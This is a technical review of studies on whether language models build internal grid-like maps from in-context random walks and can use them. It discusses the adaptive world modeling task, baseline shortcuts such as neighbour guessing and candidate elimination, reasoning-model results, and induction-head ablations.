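If Experiment 1 tests whether the model has learned the neighbours of "kite", the delay is an extra demand and the prefilled condition is the fairer measure. But Lepori and colleagues want to know whether a representation is flexibly deployable, meaning usable outside the context that gave rise to it. Coping with the delay is part of that ability, so the test should include it. Similarly, a person who can recite a definition but forgets it when asked about it a moment later has not fully grasped it.

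This defence addresses the delay but not the other differences between the two prompts. The instruction condition also words the request differently, presents the walk as the user's text instead of the model's, and requires a marker before the answer. A failure caused by any of these would be weak evidence about the model's use of the new meanings. Because the comparison changes them all at once, it cannot show which one causes the failure.

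Two simple tests would separate these explanations. An experimenter could insert a few neutral tokens after a prefilled walk, which would delay the answer without starting a new message. An experimenter could also put a familiar sequence, such as the days of the week repeated many times, into both prompts. If the models also failed to continue that sequence in the instruction condition, the format would be causing the failure. If they succeeded, the failure would be specific to meanings learned from the prompt, or at least to sequences as irregular as a random walk.

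Neither addition would show that the model doesn't use the grid, because that requires an intervention, and Experiment 1 includes none. A model that used the grid but then failed to handle the format would produce the same results.

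## Can the model reason from the definition to something new?

A model can name a neighbour of "kite" by copying from the walk, but copying fails if the question asks for the word two steps away, because that word never comes directly after "kite". Lepori and colleagues use questions of this kind in their second experiment, in a task they call *adaptive world modeling* (AWM). The prompt begins with the familiar walk, or with pairs of neighbours if the topology is a line. It then gives a few more pairs of words that illustrate a rule, such as "two steps down", and ends with a new word to which the model must apply the rule. The experimenters assign the words at random, so their ordinary meanings give no clue to the rule.

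### A prompt worked through

Matsutani and colleagues print a complete prompt for their version of the task, and it is short enough to solve by hand. Its words are all names of fruit, including cucumber.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Walk | 48 words, including the stretch "citrus, peach, lemon, pear, lemon, peach" |
| Rule examples | peach → apple, lime → fig, citrus → strawberry, berry → banana, prune → tomato, lemon → cherry |
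| Query | pear → ? |
| Correct answer | cucumber |

The walk crosses only 16 of the 24 links on the 4-by-4 grid and misses one word altogether. Together with the rule examples, it still contains enough information to reconstruct the layout. Matsutani and colleagues describe their rule as two steps to the right. Turning the grid so that the rule runs downwards gives this arrangement:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
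|---|---|---|---|
| prune | pear | lemon | peach |
| plum | berry | lime | citrus |
| tomato | cucumber | cherry | apple |
| (not visited) | banana | fig | strawberry |

A reader with this picture can find the answer two rows below "pear". The model sees no picture, and "pear" occurs only once in the walk, between two occurrences of "lemon". One can still reason from "lemon", which a rule example pairs with "cherry". Since "pear" is next to "lemon", the answer must be next to "cherry" if the rule moves every word by the same amount. In the walk, the words next to "cherry" are "lime", "fig", "apple" and "cucumber". The rule examples already account for the first three, which leaves "cucumber". Both methods combine facts from distant parts of the prompt, and neither works by repeating a pair of words from the walk.

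### Three rules on four topologies

Lepori and colleagues tested a one-step rule and a two-step rule on the same lines and grids as before. These rules move along a line or down a column of a grid. On the 5-by-5 grid, the researchers also tested a three-step rule that moves two steps down and one across. Only the one-step rule connects words that the model has already seen side by side.

Most prompts contained ten rule examples, but those for the two-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid contained six. That rule has only eight valid pairs, because the words in the bottom two rows have nothing two steps below them.

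This experiment used the same four open-weight models, context lengths and number of word assignments (1,000 for each condition) as the first. In the first experiment, a message boundary between the walk and the answer might explain the errors. Here the whole prompt was in the model's own reply, which rules out that explanation.

All four models struggled with every combination of topology and rule. The 4-by-4 grid produced some of the few respectable scores, about 40% under both the one-step and the two-step rule. Closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better on lines but not on grids.

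### What would guessing a neighbour score?

An accuracy of 40% may not reflect partial understanding of the rule, even though picking one of the sixteen words at random would give only about 6%. Lepori and colleagues point out that under a one-step rule, a model can do much better than chance without working out the rule, by recalling the words that appeared next to the query word in the walk and choosing one of them.

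On the 16-word line, fifteen words have a successor and can therefore serve as the query. The first word has a single neighbour, so the guess is certain to be right. Each of the other fourteen has two neighbours, so the guess is right half the time. The expected accuracy is

(1 + 14 × ½) / 15 = 8/15 = 53.3%.

On the 4-by-4 grid, the twelve words in the top three rows can serve as the query. Two of these are corner words with two neighbours, six are edge words with three, and four are central words with four. The expected accuracy is

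(2 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ + 4 × ¼) / 12 = 4/12 = 33.3%.

The same calculation gives the figures for the larger topologies.

| Topology | Valid pairs, one step | Valid pairs, two steps | Valid pairs, three steps | Accuracy from guessing a neighbour, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-word line | 15 | 14 | not tested | 53.3% |
| 25-word line | 24 | 23 | not tested | 52.1% |
| 4-by-4 grid | 12 | 8 | not tested | 33.3% |
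| 5-by-5 grid | 20 | 15 | 12 | 31.2% |

Under the one-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid, the models therefore beat a guesser by only about seven percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a guesser would close the gap by also ruling out any neighbour that a rule example has already given as an output, since no two words have the same word directly below them. This strategy uses the lists of neighbours and rule examples, but doesn't require any concept of "down". If the ten rule examples are chosen at random, it would be right about 59% of the time on the 4-by-4 grid and 84% on the 16-word line.

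By these calculations, a good score under the one-step rule would be hard to interpret. A model that scored 55% on the grid would look well above the published baseline but might still have no map. Matsutani and colleagues dropped the one-step rule from their version because a model can solve it by copying an adjacent word, and dropped the three-step rule because it is much harder.

### What would candidate elimination score?

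The two-step rule prevents the model from answering by copying a neighbour, but on the 4-by-4 grid it allows another shortcut. Words in the top two rows are only inputs and words in the bottom two rows are only outputs, so a word that has already appeared in a rule example can't be the answer. The model can then guess from the remaining words, which is called candidate elimination.

In the fruit prompt, the six rule examples use twelve different words and the query is a thirteenth. The three words left are "cucumber", "plum" and the word that the walk never visits. One is the answer, and the other two make up the eighth pair, which the prompt doesn't show. Any two-step prompt on this grid with six rule examples also leaves three words, as Matsutani and colleagues note for their own version. A model that has learned nothing about the grid would therefore be right a third of the time by guessing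 among the unused words.

Lepori and colleagues give a baseline only for the one-step rules. Their two-step prompts on the 4-by-4 grid also had six rule examples and eight valid pairs, so elimination would have given 33.3% there too. This figure is inferred from the design, and the published accuracies cannot be used to tell whether the models eliminated anything. The models' 40% accuracy is well above 6%, which suggests that they often located the answer on the grid, but if elimination accounts for 33.3%, only about seven points are left for the grid to explain.

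Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two routes, so Matsutani and colleagues measure how often a model picks one of the three remaining words and how often it is right when it does. Accuracy is the product of these two figures. A model that always picks one of the three and is right 40% of the time has mostly just eliminated the other thirteen words. A model that picks one of the three only half the time, but is right 80% of the time when it does, also has 40% accuracy, and it must have some way of telling the three words apart. Choosing at random among all sixteen words would give 18.75% for the first figure and 33.3% for the second.

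Elimination is much weaker elsewhere. On the 5-by-5 grid, words in the middle row can be both inputs and outputs under the two-step rule, so a word that appears as an input in a rule example can still be the answer. Ten rule examples exclude only ten outputs, which leaves 14 or 15 candidates. The relatively good score on the 4-by-4 grid may therefore be due partly to the small number of candidates left, as well as to the smaller grid being easier to represent.

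A long walk adds another clue. Words two steps apart on the grid sometimes occur two places apart in the walk. A guesser could therefore rule out any of the three remaining words that has never occurred two places before or after the query word. If the walk is long enough to contain every such sequence, guessing among the rest would be right about 80% of the time over all 56 combinations of a query and a missing pair. On the 4-by-4 grid, the right answer occurs two places from the query word once every 70 to 100 words on average. The walks in Lepori and colleagues' experiment ranged from 100 to 850 words on this grid, so the clue was often available. Matsutani and colleagues exclude this clue by using walks of 48 to 80 words and discarding any query whose answer occurs exactly two places away.

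The models in the original experiment scored far below 80%, so they didn't make good use of this clue either. A failure to consult a map doesn't fully explain their errors, because they could have answered most of the questions from simpler evidence in the prompt.

### Can the models learn the rule when the layout is stated?

A model might encode the grid perfectly and still fail because it cannot work out a rule from a few pairs. To test this, Lepori and colleagues described the 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids outright, with a line of text that gave the two coordinates of each word. The rule examples and the query followed as before.

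Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt stated the coordinates. Some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid under the one-step and two-step rules, although results varied by model. Models could still use elimination, but that alone would give only one-third accuracy under the two-step rule, so the models that exceeded 75% must have used the coordinates or something equivalent. This result rules out a general inability to infer a rule from pairs of words.

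For a model that stayed well below 75%, trouble learning the rule may explain part of the failure, so Lepori and colleagues conclude only that rule learning can't fully explain the errors. The fair comparison is between the same model's two scores, because its score with stated coordinates shows roughly how well it could do if it knew the layout perfectly.

Stating the coordinates also makes the rule easier to see. If one word has the coordinates (0, 1) and its partner has (2, 1), the rule is to add 2 to the first number, which is written in the prompt. The ordinary task includes no numbers. A model could be good at adding 2 to a written number but have no operation for moving two places through its own hidden states. The control shows that the models can use the rule when the coordinates are written out, but not whether they can use it when they aren't.

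The description is also far shorter than the walk, with sixteen lines instead of several hundred words, and it states each fact once in a fixed format. Some of the gain may therefore come from facts being easier to find in a short list. A prompt that lists the 24 pairs of neighbours without coordinates would help test this, because it would be as short as the description but the model would still have to work out the layout.

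### Does the grid survive in the rule examples?

If the coordinates help because the model otherwise lacks access to the layout, there might be signs of this in the hidden states. The words in the rule examples are the same words that occurred in the walk, so one can ask whether their hidden states still reflect the grid. Lepori and colleagues compared the two with a relative Dirichlet energy:

*R* = *E*(rule examples) / *E*(walk)

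They describe the ratio in the opposite order, but only this order fits their interpretation that a value above 1 means a worse encoding in the rule examples. For the four-word line used earlier to illustrate the energy, with the states in the walk evenly spaced, *R* is about 1.7 if the states in the rule examples separate only the two halves of the line. If those states are in random order, *R* is about 3.3 on average.

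For each model and topology, they ran 50 new AWM prompts. They averaged each word's hidden states over the same window at the end of the walk as before, and separately over the rule examples, keeping only the words found in both. For comparison, they computed the ratio for hidden states from the first position of a walk, where a word has no walk before it and so cannot yet reflect the grid.

The models encoded the grid less well in the rule examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not use this representation to learn the rule. If the state of "lemon" in a rule example no longer reflects the word's position on the grid, comparing it with the state of "cherry" will not reveal a movement of two steps.

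This reading is uncertain because a model does not need to rebuild the grid inside the rule examples to use it. Attention heads can attend to the walk from any later token, so the model could in principle look up the position of "lemon" there. A higher energy in the rule examples shows that the pattern is weaker at those tokens, but the model may still use the pattern where it is strong.

The measure may also exaggerate the loss. On the 4-by-4 grid, a window of 50 tokens contains each word about three times on average, while the six examples of the two-step rule contain each of their words once. Averaging over fewer occurrences leaves more noise, and independent noise adds about the same amount to the squared distance between every pair of words. This moves the energy towards its chance value even if the underlying pattern has not changed. Comparing the rule examples with single occurrences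 from the walk would remove this difference.

The surrounding text also differs between walks and rule examples. In a walk, each word directly follows one of its neighbours on the grid, and at least part of the recovered grid reflects that preceding word. In a rule example, each word directly follows a label, and the other member of the pair is two steps away on the grid. This difference alone could raise the energy. If so, the rule examples would be losing a trace of the preceding word, which may never have helped much in finding the word two steps down.

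### Longer walks, a different format and repeated presentations

Lepori and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt, but none helped. They extended the context to 1,500 words for gemma-3-27b, the largest of the four models. This more than quadrupled the original 350 words for the 4-by-4 grid, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to have caused the errors there. The context for the 25-word line was already 1,350 words long, so extending it was a much weaker test.

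They also moved the instructions, the walk and the rule examples into the user's message, again for gemma-3-27b. Accuracy was about as poor as before, so this model's failure doesn't depend on the unusual practice of writing the problem into its own reply. The model failed with the problem in either place, which makes the evidence of failure stronger than in the first experiment, where the models succeeded in one of the two. Neither change was tested on the other three models.

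Alternatively, a model may treat the walk and the rule examples as unrelated lists, since nothing in the prompt states that the examples follow from the arrangement behind the walk. To make the connection clearer, Lepori and colleagues presented the two parts three times in a row before the query. Each presentation had a 500-word walk on a 5-by-5 grid followed by three rule examples. The models still performed poorly.

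This evidence is weaker than it looks because all three presentations used the same rule and put the same words in the same places. The prompt amounts to one walk of 1,500 words with nine rule examples spread through it. The walk and the pairs alternate, but the model never sees the rule applied to a new arrangement. Matsutani and colleagues add that identical assignments might allow copying or elimination across presentations. They instead used demonstrations with new assignments of words, which raised accuracy in the models they tested. The repeated prompt therefore rules out little more than the possibility that the model needed to see the same material again.

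It also used only the 5-by-5 grid, so it cannot show whether repetition would have raised the 40% on the smaller grid.

### New word pairs while continuing a walk

The poor results on AWM do not mean that models are limited to the exact word pairs they have seen. Hosseini and colleagues built a hidden 4-by-4 grid in which each place had four words instead of one. Whenever the walk reached a place, the model saw one of that place's four words, chosen at random. Two linked places could therefore produce many word pairs, and the experimenters could leave some of these out of the context without removing the link.

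Suppose two linked places have four words each. The first place's words include "rain" and "desk", and the second's include "spoon" and "hill". The context might contain the pairs "rain, hill", "desk, hill" and "desk, spoon", but never "rain, spoon". The model can predict "rain, spoon" only by treating "rain" and "desk" as two names for one place, or at least as words with the same kinds of neighbours. The test walks had withheld pairs like this, after contexts of up to 2,048 tokens.

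Hosseini and colleagues again measured how straight a path the successive hidden states follow. They found that longer context straightened the path for the withheld pairs too, and concluded that the model had inferred the underlying grid. This inference goes beyond copying a word pair, but it is smaller than the one AWM requires. A withheld pair is still a single step, and the model encounters it while reading a walk, which is also how it formed the representation. The evidence also comes from the shape of the hidden states, so it does not show that the model would answer "spoon" if asked what can follow "rain".

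## Does writing out reasoning close the gap?

The open-weight models in the first two experiments answered without writing out any reasoning. A person solving the same puzzle would probably list which words occur next to each other and sketch the arrangement on paper. Reasoning models can do something similar by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In their third experiment, Lepori and colleagues tested whether this written reasoning can make up for a model's failure to use hidden representations it has formed.

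Text that a model writes becomes part of its context, so attention heads can draw on it as they draw on the prompt. Take the nine-word grid from the next-word experiment, with lamp, river and coat in the top row, drum, salt and kite in the middle row, and fern, clock and boat in the bottom row. Suppose the rule is two steps down, a rule example pairs "river" with "clock", and the query is "lamp". A model could begin by writing three lists of neighbours:

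- lamp: river, drum
- river: lamp, coat, salt
- drum: lamp, salt, fern

Three words are two steps from "lamp": "coat", "salt" and "fern". "Salt" shares two neighbours with "lamp", "river" and "drum", so it lies diagonally from "lamp". The other two each share only one neighbour with "lamp", so they lie in a straight line from it. Since "lamp" is next to "river", its answer must be next to "clock", and only "fern" is. Every step uses a few facts already on the page, so no hidden state has to contain the whole grid.

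### Four reasoning models from 2025

The experiment used four models from 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Lepori and colleagues published the results at the ACL conference in July 2026.

The topologies and rules were the same as for the open-weight models. Each prompt contained a walk of 1,500 words for a grid or 1,500 pairs of neighbours for a line, so each link in the 16-word line appeared 100 times on average. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, a limit that prevented timeouts and made little difference in early trials. The GPT-5 models set the length of their own reasoning. Lepori and colleagues accepted this difference because they wanted to know whether any model could do the task, not which one was best.

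None of the four models solved the task completely. Many did markedly better than the open-weight models, and some reached respectable accuracy on lines under both the one-step and two-step rules, but accuracy fell sharply on grids.

The success on lines needs some care. Guessing a neighbour already gives 53% under the one-step rule on the 16-word line, so the two-step rule is the better test. Matsutani and colleagues left lines out of their version because a model can solve a walk along a line by copying the word from two places earlier. That shortcut doesn't explain the result here, because these prompts listed random pairs, and words two places apart usually came from unrelated pairs. A model had to join "A, B" to "B, C". It could still do fairly well without knowing which way the rule pointed. Of the fourteen possible queries on the 16-word line, two have a single word two steps away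 and twelve have one on each side, so a model that picked among these words at random would score

(2 + 12 × ½) / 14 = 57.1%.

The reason grids are so much harder is still an open question. A line is easy to rebuild in writing because the word at one end has one neighbour and each further word adds just one more. A grid branches at almost every word, and the model has to tell straight lines from diagonals.

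But the lists of neighbours are enough to answer most two-step questions on the 4-by-4 grid. For every query, only two words share exactly one neighbour with the query word: the correct answer, two rows below, and a word in the same row. With six examples of the rule, the word in the same row has already appeared as an input in six cases out of seven, so the model can rule it out. A model that used this method and guessed in the remaining cases would be right about 93% of the time. The complete lists contain only 64 words, far below the limit of 5,000 tokens, although finding the neighbours in a long walk would take more. Written reasoning could therefore have solved these problems in principle, and the models either didn't find such a method or made mistakes carrying it out.

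The reasoning models' results on lines and grids also follow a different pattern from those of the open-weight models, which had some of their best scores on the 4-by-4 grid. The reasoning models may have reached their answers in a different way, but the evidence is weak because the two groups also differ in training and mostly in the length of their prompts.

No one appears to have published results for AWM or graph tracing on the reasoning models of 2026 with reasoning switched on. The closest work is by Matsutani and colleagues, who tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus but suppressed their reasoning or set it low. The collapse on grids was found in four older models, and their successors may do much better.

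### How much does the prompt have to give away?

Two further tests gave the Gemini models more of the solution. In one, the prompt stated every word's coordinates, as in the earlier control for the open-weight models. In the other, the prompt gave a strong hint. It stated the size of the grid and explained that the rule examples map words at one position to words at another, but it did not give any word's position.

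| What the prompt provides | What the model must still work out | Result for the Gemini models on grids |
|---|---|---|
| Walk and rule examples | Shape of the grid, positions of the words, rule | Accuracy collapses |
| The same, with the hint | Positions of the words, exact rule | Better, but not perfect |
| Coordinates and rule examples | Rule | Ceiling accuracy |

When given the coordinates, both models scored close to the maximum, so difficulty with the rule can't explain their errors.

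The improvement with the hint shows that part of the difficulty is not knowing what to look for. A model that reads 1,500 unrelated words and a few pairs may never consider that the words are arranged on a grid. Lepori and colleagues take the improvement as further evidence that reasoning models succeed by representing the topology. However, the hint reveals both the shape of the grid and the fact that the rule is about positions, and the gain could come from either. The errors that remain despite the hint probably come from placing the words incorrectly, since the same models hardly ever fail once they have the coordinates.

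Lepori and colleagues also asked the Gemini models directly what they had inferred. Using 1,000 random walks on 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids, they asked the models to describe the structure of the transition matrix, a table of how likely each word is to follow each other word. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked a description correct if it referred to a grid of the right size. Both models did well, though not perfectly.

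This grading is very lenient. A description could pass without saying where any word belongs, and a model that counted sixteen different words might guess a 4-by-4 grid from that alone. Pro also graded its own descriptions as well as Flash's. As Lepori and colleagues point out, the share of walks for which the models knew the full arrangement must be lower than the reported score, but the test doesn't show how much lower. Asking the models for the grid itself and checking the position of every word, allowing for rotations and reflections, would measure that share.

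The request for a description also helps the model by revealing that the walk has a structure worth describing. With the AWM prompt, the model has to infer this itself. A model could therefore describe the grid when asked and still fail to reconstruct it when the rule examples required it.

### Good neighbours, bad maps

All the reasoning models except Flash did well at next-word prediction, which the open-weight models struggled with in the instruction condition. They did especially well on grids, which Lepori and colleagues found surprising. A grid does offer more correct answers, since a word on the 4-by-4 grid has three neighbours on average, compared with fewer than two on the 16-word line.

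A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between the walk and the answer, so the delay can be far longer than the few formatting tokens in the original test. These models still named a valid neighbour, so a delay does not necessarily prevent a model from answering. They could find the last word of the walk, write down some of the words that had followed it earlier, and choose one.

The same models failed on grids once the question was about a word further away. They could report individual links in the grid but rarely combined enough of them to apply the rule.

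### When less reasoning helps

To isolate the effect of written reasoning, Lepori and colleagues compared each Gemini model with itself, because Gemini and open-weight models differ in many other ways. They switched off Flash's reasoning and cut Pro's to 128 tokens, the minimum it allows. That is enough for a few facts about the query word, but the neighbour lists for a 4-by-4 grid would use up nearly all of it.

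Pro often did worse on both tasks with the shorter reasoning allowance, which suggests that its written reasoning contributes to its answers. Flash's results were mixed, but in many cases its accuracy improved drastically when it could not reason in writing at all, most clearly in next-word prediction on lines. Flash's low accuracy on that task must be due at least partly to its written reasoning, since the same prompt gave better answers without it.

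Lepori and colleagues offer an explanation they call speculative. Without written reasoning, Flash has to rely on the hidden states it computed while reading the prompt, which very likely came to reflect the topology. Training may have taught the model to use such representations in this one narrow setting, and a faulty chain of thought may normally override them.

Results from an open-weight model give some support for this. On the hidden grid where each place had four words, Hosseini and colleagues found that the model's scores for the next word separated neighbours from non-neighbours, even for word pairs that they had withheld from the context. The model wrote no reasoning, so its hidden states were enough to extend the pattern to new pairs. But Flash is a different model, and this result doesn't show what it does.

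A simpler explanation fits the ablation equally well. The largest gains came in a task that a model can solve by copying a word that appeared next to the current one. A chain of thought can introduce errors, such as misreporting the last word or searching for a pattern in a list of randomly ordered pairs. Switching off the chain of thought would remove these errors and leave the copying intact, so performance could improve even if the model used no map.

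Measuring accuracy can't show which of the two explanations is right, and nobody outside Google can probe or alter Flash's hidden states. Researchers could instead take an open-weight model with optional reasoning, switch the reasoning off, and delete the grid pattern from its hidden states.

### What a closed model's answers can show

Experimenters can't check whether a Gemini or GPT-5 model encodes the grid, because they don't have access to its hidden states. It is reasonable to guess that these models do, since many open-weight models do. But a wrong answer could mean either that the model has no internal grid or that it has one and fails to use it.

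When a model reasons in writing and answers correctly, it is still hard to tell whether it used its hidden representation of the grid. If it writes out a correct map and applies the rule to it, it has turned the problem into the version with stated coordinates, which the Gemini models solve almost perfectly. It could have assembled the map from copied pairs of neighbours, and the hidden representation might have helped or might have had no effect. Solving the problem this way doesn't mean the model can use its hidden representation flexibly. Lepori and colleagues similarly suggest that written reasoning may offer an alternative pathway, and acknowledge that they don't understand how it works or how it relates to the hidden states.

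To test whether a model uses its written reasoning, an experimenter could swap two words in a map that the reasoning contains and let the model continue from there. An answer that follows the altered map would show that the text carries the information. The experimenter would need permission to edit the reasoning, and the test would not show how the model produced the map.

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares the two routes more directly, in models whose hidden states can be inspected. It gives the models graph-search problems, in which they start from one point and have to choose among candidate answers. Some of the models reason "latently", computing intermediate steps in hidden states instead of words, and these models represented the intermediate variables of a search internally. The model that wrote a chain of thought and the models that answered directly showed no comparable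 match to those variables.

The direct-answer model relied partly on a shortcut, the number of links leading into a candidate. Changing that number strongly affected its accuracy but barely affected the accuracy of the chain-of-thought model. Writing out steps therefore protected the chain-of-thought model from this shortcut, even though the variables for the search were not found inside it. This suggests that the model carried out the search in the written text, though the variables may have been present but undetected.

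### Writing helps on related tasks

Mazes test whether a model can use a map without having to discover it, because the prompt states the layout. Das and Dube (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on mazes from 5 by 5 to 7 by 7 and asked it to reason step by step. It solved 80–86% when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 16–34% when the prompt showed the maze as a visual grid. The same model failed on grids in AWM, but it can reason over a grid of similar size when given a list of links. In AWM, it would first have to extract that list from the walk. It would also have to work out directions, which it doesn't need in a maze because a path only has to follow links from one cell to the next.

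Writing out reasoning may help simply because it gives a model somewhere outside its hidden states to keep track of the problem. *GraphWalk* (2026) reports that models without reasoning scored 0% on a 10-by-10 maze that small reasoning models could solve, but 100% when given a couple of simple navigation tools. The tools kept track of the maze, so the models didn't need a chain of thought or a better internal map.

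*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* comes closer to testing whether models can infer a structure, which neither maze study requires. It uses a text version of a game called Alchemy, in which the player has to work out a hidden causal structure by combining observations from several trials. Models struggled to improve from one trial to the next, but began to improve when prompted to summarise their observations regularly. Some could also relearn the structure after the rules changed without warning.

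The models' summaries contained only information they had already seen, so the improvement came from writing it out. A comparable change to AWM would be to ask the model for an updated list of neighbours after every hundred words of the walk. The model would then build the map in small steps, instead of recovering it from 1,500 words after reading the question.

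## Does the internal map cause the answers, or is it a by-product?

Park and colleagues argue that a model continues the walk well because it has reorganised its hidden states to match the grid. ICLR Blogposts explains the same results more simply. It argues that the model copies words that followed the current word earlier in the walk, and that the copying machinery leaves a grid in the hidden states as a side effect. If so, the grid never helped the model find the word one step away, so it is unsurprising that a model with a clear internal grid cannot find the word two steps down.

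### How an induction circuit continues the walk

The proposed mechanism is an induction circuit, which combines two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head, in a later layer, attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had already described attention heads that copy tokens in this way.

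Suppose that "apple" has the neighbours "bird" and "house", and that a walk begins "apple bird milk" and returns to "apple" much later.

1. When the model reads "bird", a previous-token head copies information about "apple" into the hidden state of "bird". That state now records both the current word and the one before it.
2. When the walk returns to "apple", an induction head gives a high weight to earlier hidden states that record "apple" as the preceding word. One of these belongs to "bird".
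3. The induction head copies "bird" into the current hidden state, which raises the score of "bird" as the next word.

If a later visit to "apple" led to "house", the circuit retrieves "house" as well and divides the probability between the two words. The walk moves only between neighbours, so every word the circuit retrieves is a valid answer. The circuit can do this without representing rows, columns or distance. It can also get a full score without retrieving every neighbour, because a single successor seen earlier can be enough.

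The circuit has no successor to retrieve on the first visit to a word. A model that had learned the structure of the task could still answer, because every link runs both ways and the word it has just left is always a valid next step. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* marks the point at which copying an observed successor becomes possible, and notes that this point is not an upper limit on graph learning. A model that exceeded it would be doing more than repeating successors, but it might only have learned that any step can be reversed, which is far less than having a map.

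### Switching off the heads

To find the relevant heads, ICLR Blogposts gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens. In the repeated half, an induction head should attend 31 places back, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. A previous-token head should attend one place back. Each of the model's 1,024 heads received two scores, one for its average attention weight 31 places back and one for its average weight one place back. The test contains no grid, so it does not favour heads that track one.

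ICLR Blogposts then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero while the model read 1,400-word walks on the 4-by-4 grid. It averaged accuracy over sixteen walks, one from each starting word. For comparison, it zeroed random heads that were in neither list's top 32.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not shown |
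| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still clear |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against Park and colleagues' claim. Accuracy fell by more than half even though the grid remained, so an intact grid is not enough for good predictions. Showing that the grid is also unnecessary would require good predictions without it, and neither ablation produced that result. Removing the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the predictions. This would happen if these heads built the grid and the model used it to find its answers, but also if they supplied the induction heads with the information they need and produced the grid as a side effect.

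The ablations also leave some accuracy unexplained. Picking one of the sixteen words at random gives an accuracy of about 0.19, so the score of 0.40 without the top induction heads is still about twice chance. Accuracy in that condition also kept rising as the walk grew longer, whereas it levelled off without the previous-token heads. Something other than the 32 removed heads was therefore learning from the walk, possibly weaker induction heads that were not removed, heads that copy less exactly, or the map itself. ICLR Blogposts claims in its abstract that induction circuits can fully explain performance, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. It is more cautious about the geometry, saying only that it "may be a byproduct".

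### A map that nothing computed for use

The mixing account of the geometry needs only the first step of the circuit. As with the four-word line, averaging states that each carry a trace of the preceding word can produce a map. ICLR Blogposts writes the averaged state of word *i* as

*ẽ*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ + (1/|*N*(*i*)|) Σ *e*ⱼ,

where *e*ᵢ is the word's original vector and the sum runs over its neighbours *N*(*i*).

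Take four words A, B, C and D in a ring, so that A and C are opposite each other, as are B and D. Let their vectors *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have length one and stand at right angles. Every pair of words is then at squared distance 2, and there is no map. Applying the formula gives

- A: *a* + (*b* + *d*)/2
- B: *b* + (*a* + *c*)/2
- C: *c* + (*b* + *d*)/2
- D: *d* + (*a* + *c*)/2

A and C have the same two neighbours, so both change by the same amount, and the squared distance between them is still 2. The difference between A and B is now (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)/2, so the squared distance between neighbours has fallen from 2 to 1. These are the squared distances between the corners of a square with sides of length one.

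This map is perfect by the usual measures. Its distance correlation is 1, and its Dirichlet energy is 0.5, the lowest possible for this ring unless all four words are at the same point. But the calculation produced the map without searching for a ring, and no later step uses the ring.

The account also extends to lists of random pairs, which ICLR Blogposts did not test. Without separators between the words, the second word of each pair follows a neighbour, but the first follows a random word from the previous pair. Half of the mixing then adds the same average to every word, which does not affect distances. On the ring of four, neighbours end up at squared distance 1.25 instead of 1, so the map is weaker but still present.

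### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a previous-token head adds the preceding word's vector unchanged. ICLR Blogposts acknowledges that real heads cannot do this. Each head first transforms what it copies, and a single head can pass on only part of a hidden state.

The ring shows that mixing produces the right map only if the copied information resembles the original word closely enough. Suppose that the head writes the preceding word in a separate set of directions, so that A becomes *a* + (*b*\* + *d*\*)/2, where *b*\* and *d*\* are at right angles to all the original vectors. The squared distance between A and C is still 2, because the same vector is added to both, but the squared distance between A and B is now 3. The words that belong together are now the furthest apart, and the energy is 0.75, worse than the 0.67 expected by chance.

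Llama's individual hidden states seem to somewhat resemble mixtures of word vectors, since "math" after "plane" tends to lie between the averages for the two words. jackransome also compared the map's two main directions across repeated runs. They were nearly the same when the words kept their places, but barely aligned when the same words were shuffled. This is expected under mixing, because the directions are then combinations of particular words' vectors and depend on which words are neighbours. A general-purpose map would more plausibly have fixed directions for "along the row" and "down the column" that any set of words could use.

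A second problem is timing. Previous-token heads work from the start of a walk, but the grid becomes clearly visible only after many words. ICLR Blogposts does not explain this delay. It cannot be due only to short walks not yet having placed each word after all its neighbours, because the 50-word windows that Park and colleagues pooled from sixteen walks contain roughly 30 occurrences of even a corner word. Beyond 50 words of context, the averages cover no more occurrences, yet the grid kept getting clearer between 200 and 1,400 words, so something in the individual states must change as well.

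### Mixing in every layer

For a fuller account of the timing, ICLR Blogposts points to Yang and colleagues, who follow the mixing through all the layers of a simplified network. In each layer, the vector *z* of a word becomes

*z*′ = ρ_A *z* + ρ_B *m* + *k*,

where *m* is a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors and *k* is the same for every word. The weights ρ_A and ρ_B are the shares of attention that go to the word's own occurrences and to those of its neighbours. A further transformation follows in each layer, and Yang and colleagues prove that it does not undo the effect as long as it is reasonably well behaved.

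Repeated mixing on a ring of eight words makes the slowest patterns dominate. Random vectors contain patterns of every kind, from ones that rise and fall once around the ring to ones that alternate at every word. If the two weights are equal, each round of mixing strengthens the slowest pattern, which rises and falls once, by a factor of 1.7 relative to one that rises and falls twice. After four rounds the factor is 8.5. The alternating pattern disappears in the first round. The slowest patterns draw a circle in a PCA plot, so the ring comes to dominate with depth.

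This mixing also explains how the new arrangement can hide a word's familiar meaning. On a random grid, similar words such as two fruits are usually scattered, so their similarity forms an irregular pattern that mixing gradually removes. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues found that, as predicted, overall energy fell across layers while the energy in the slowest patterns rose. They also attribute the recovered grid's uneven spacing to mixing, because the average weights each link in proportion to how often the walk visits both of its words. A link between two central words counts about 2.7 times as much as one at a corner.

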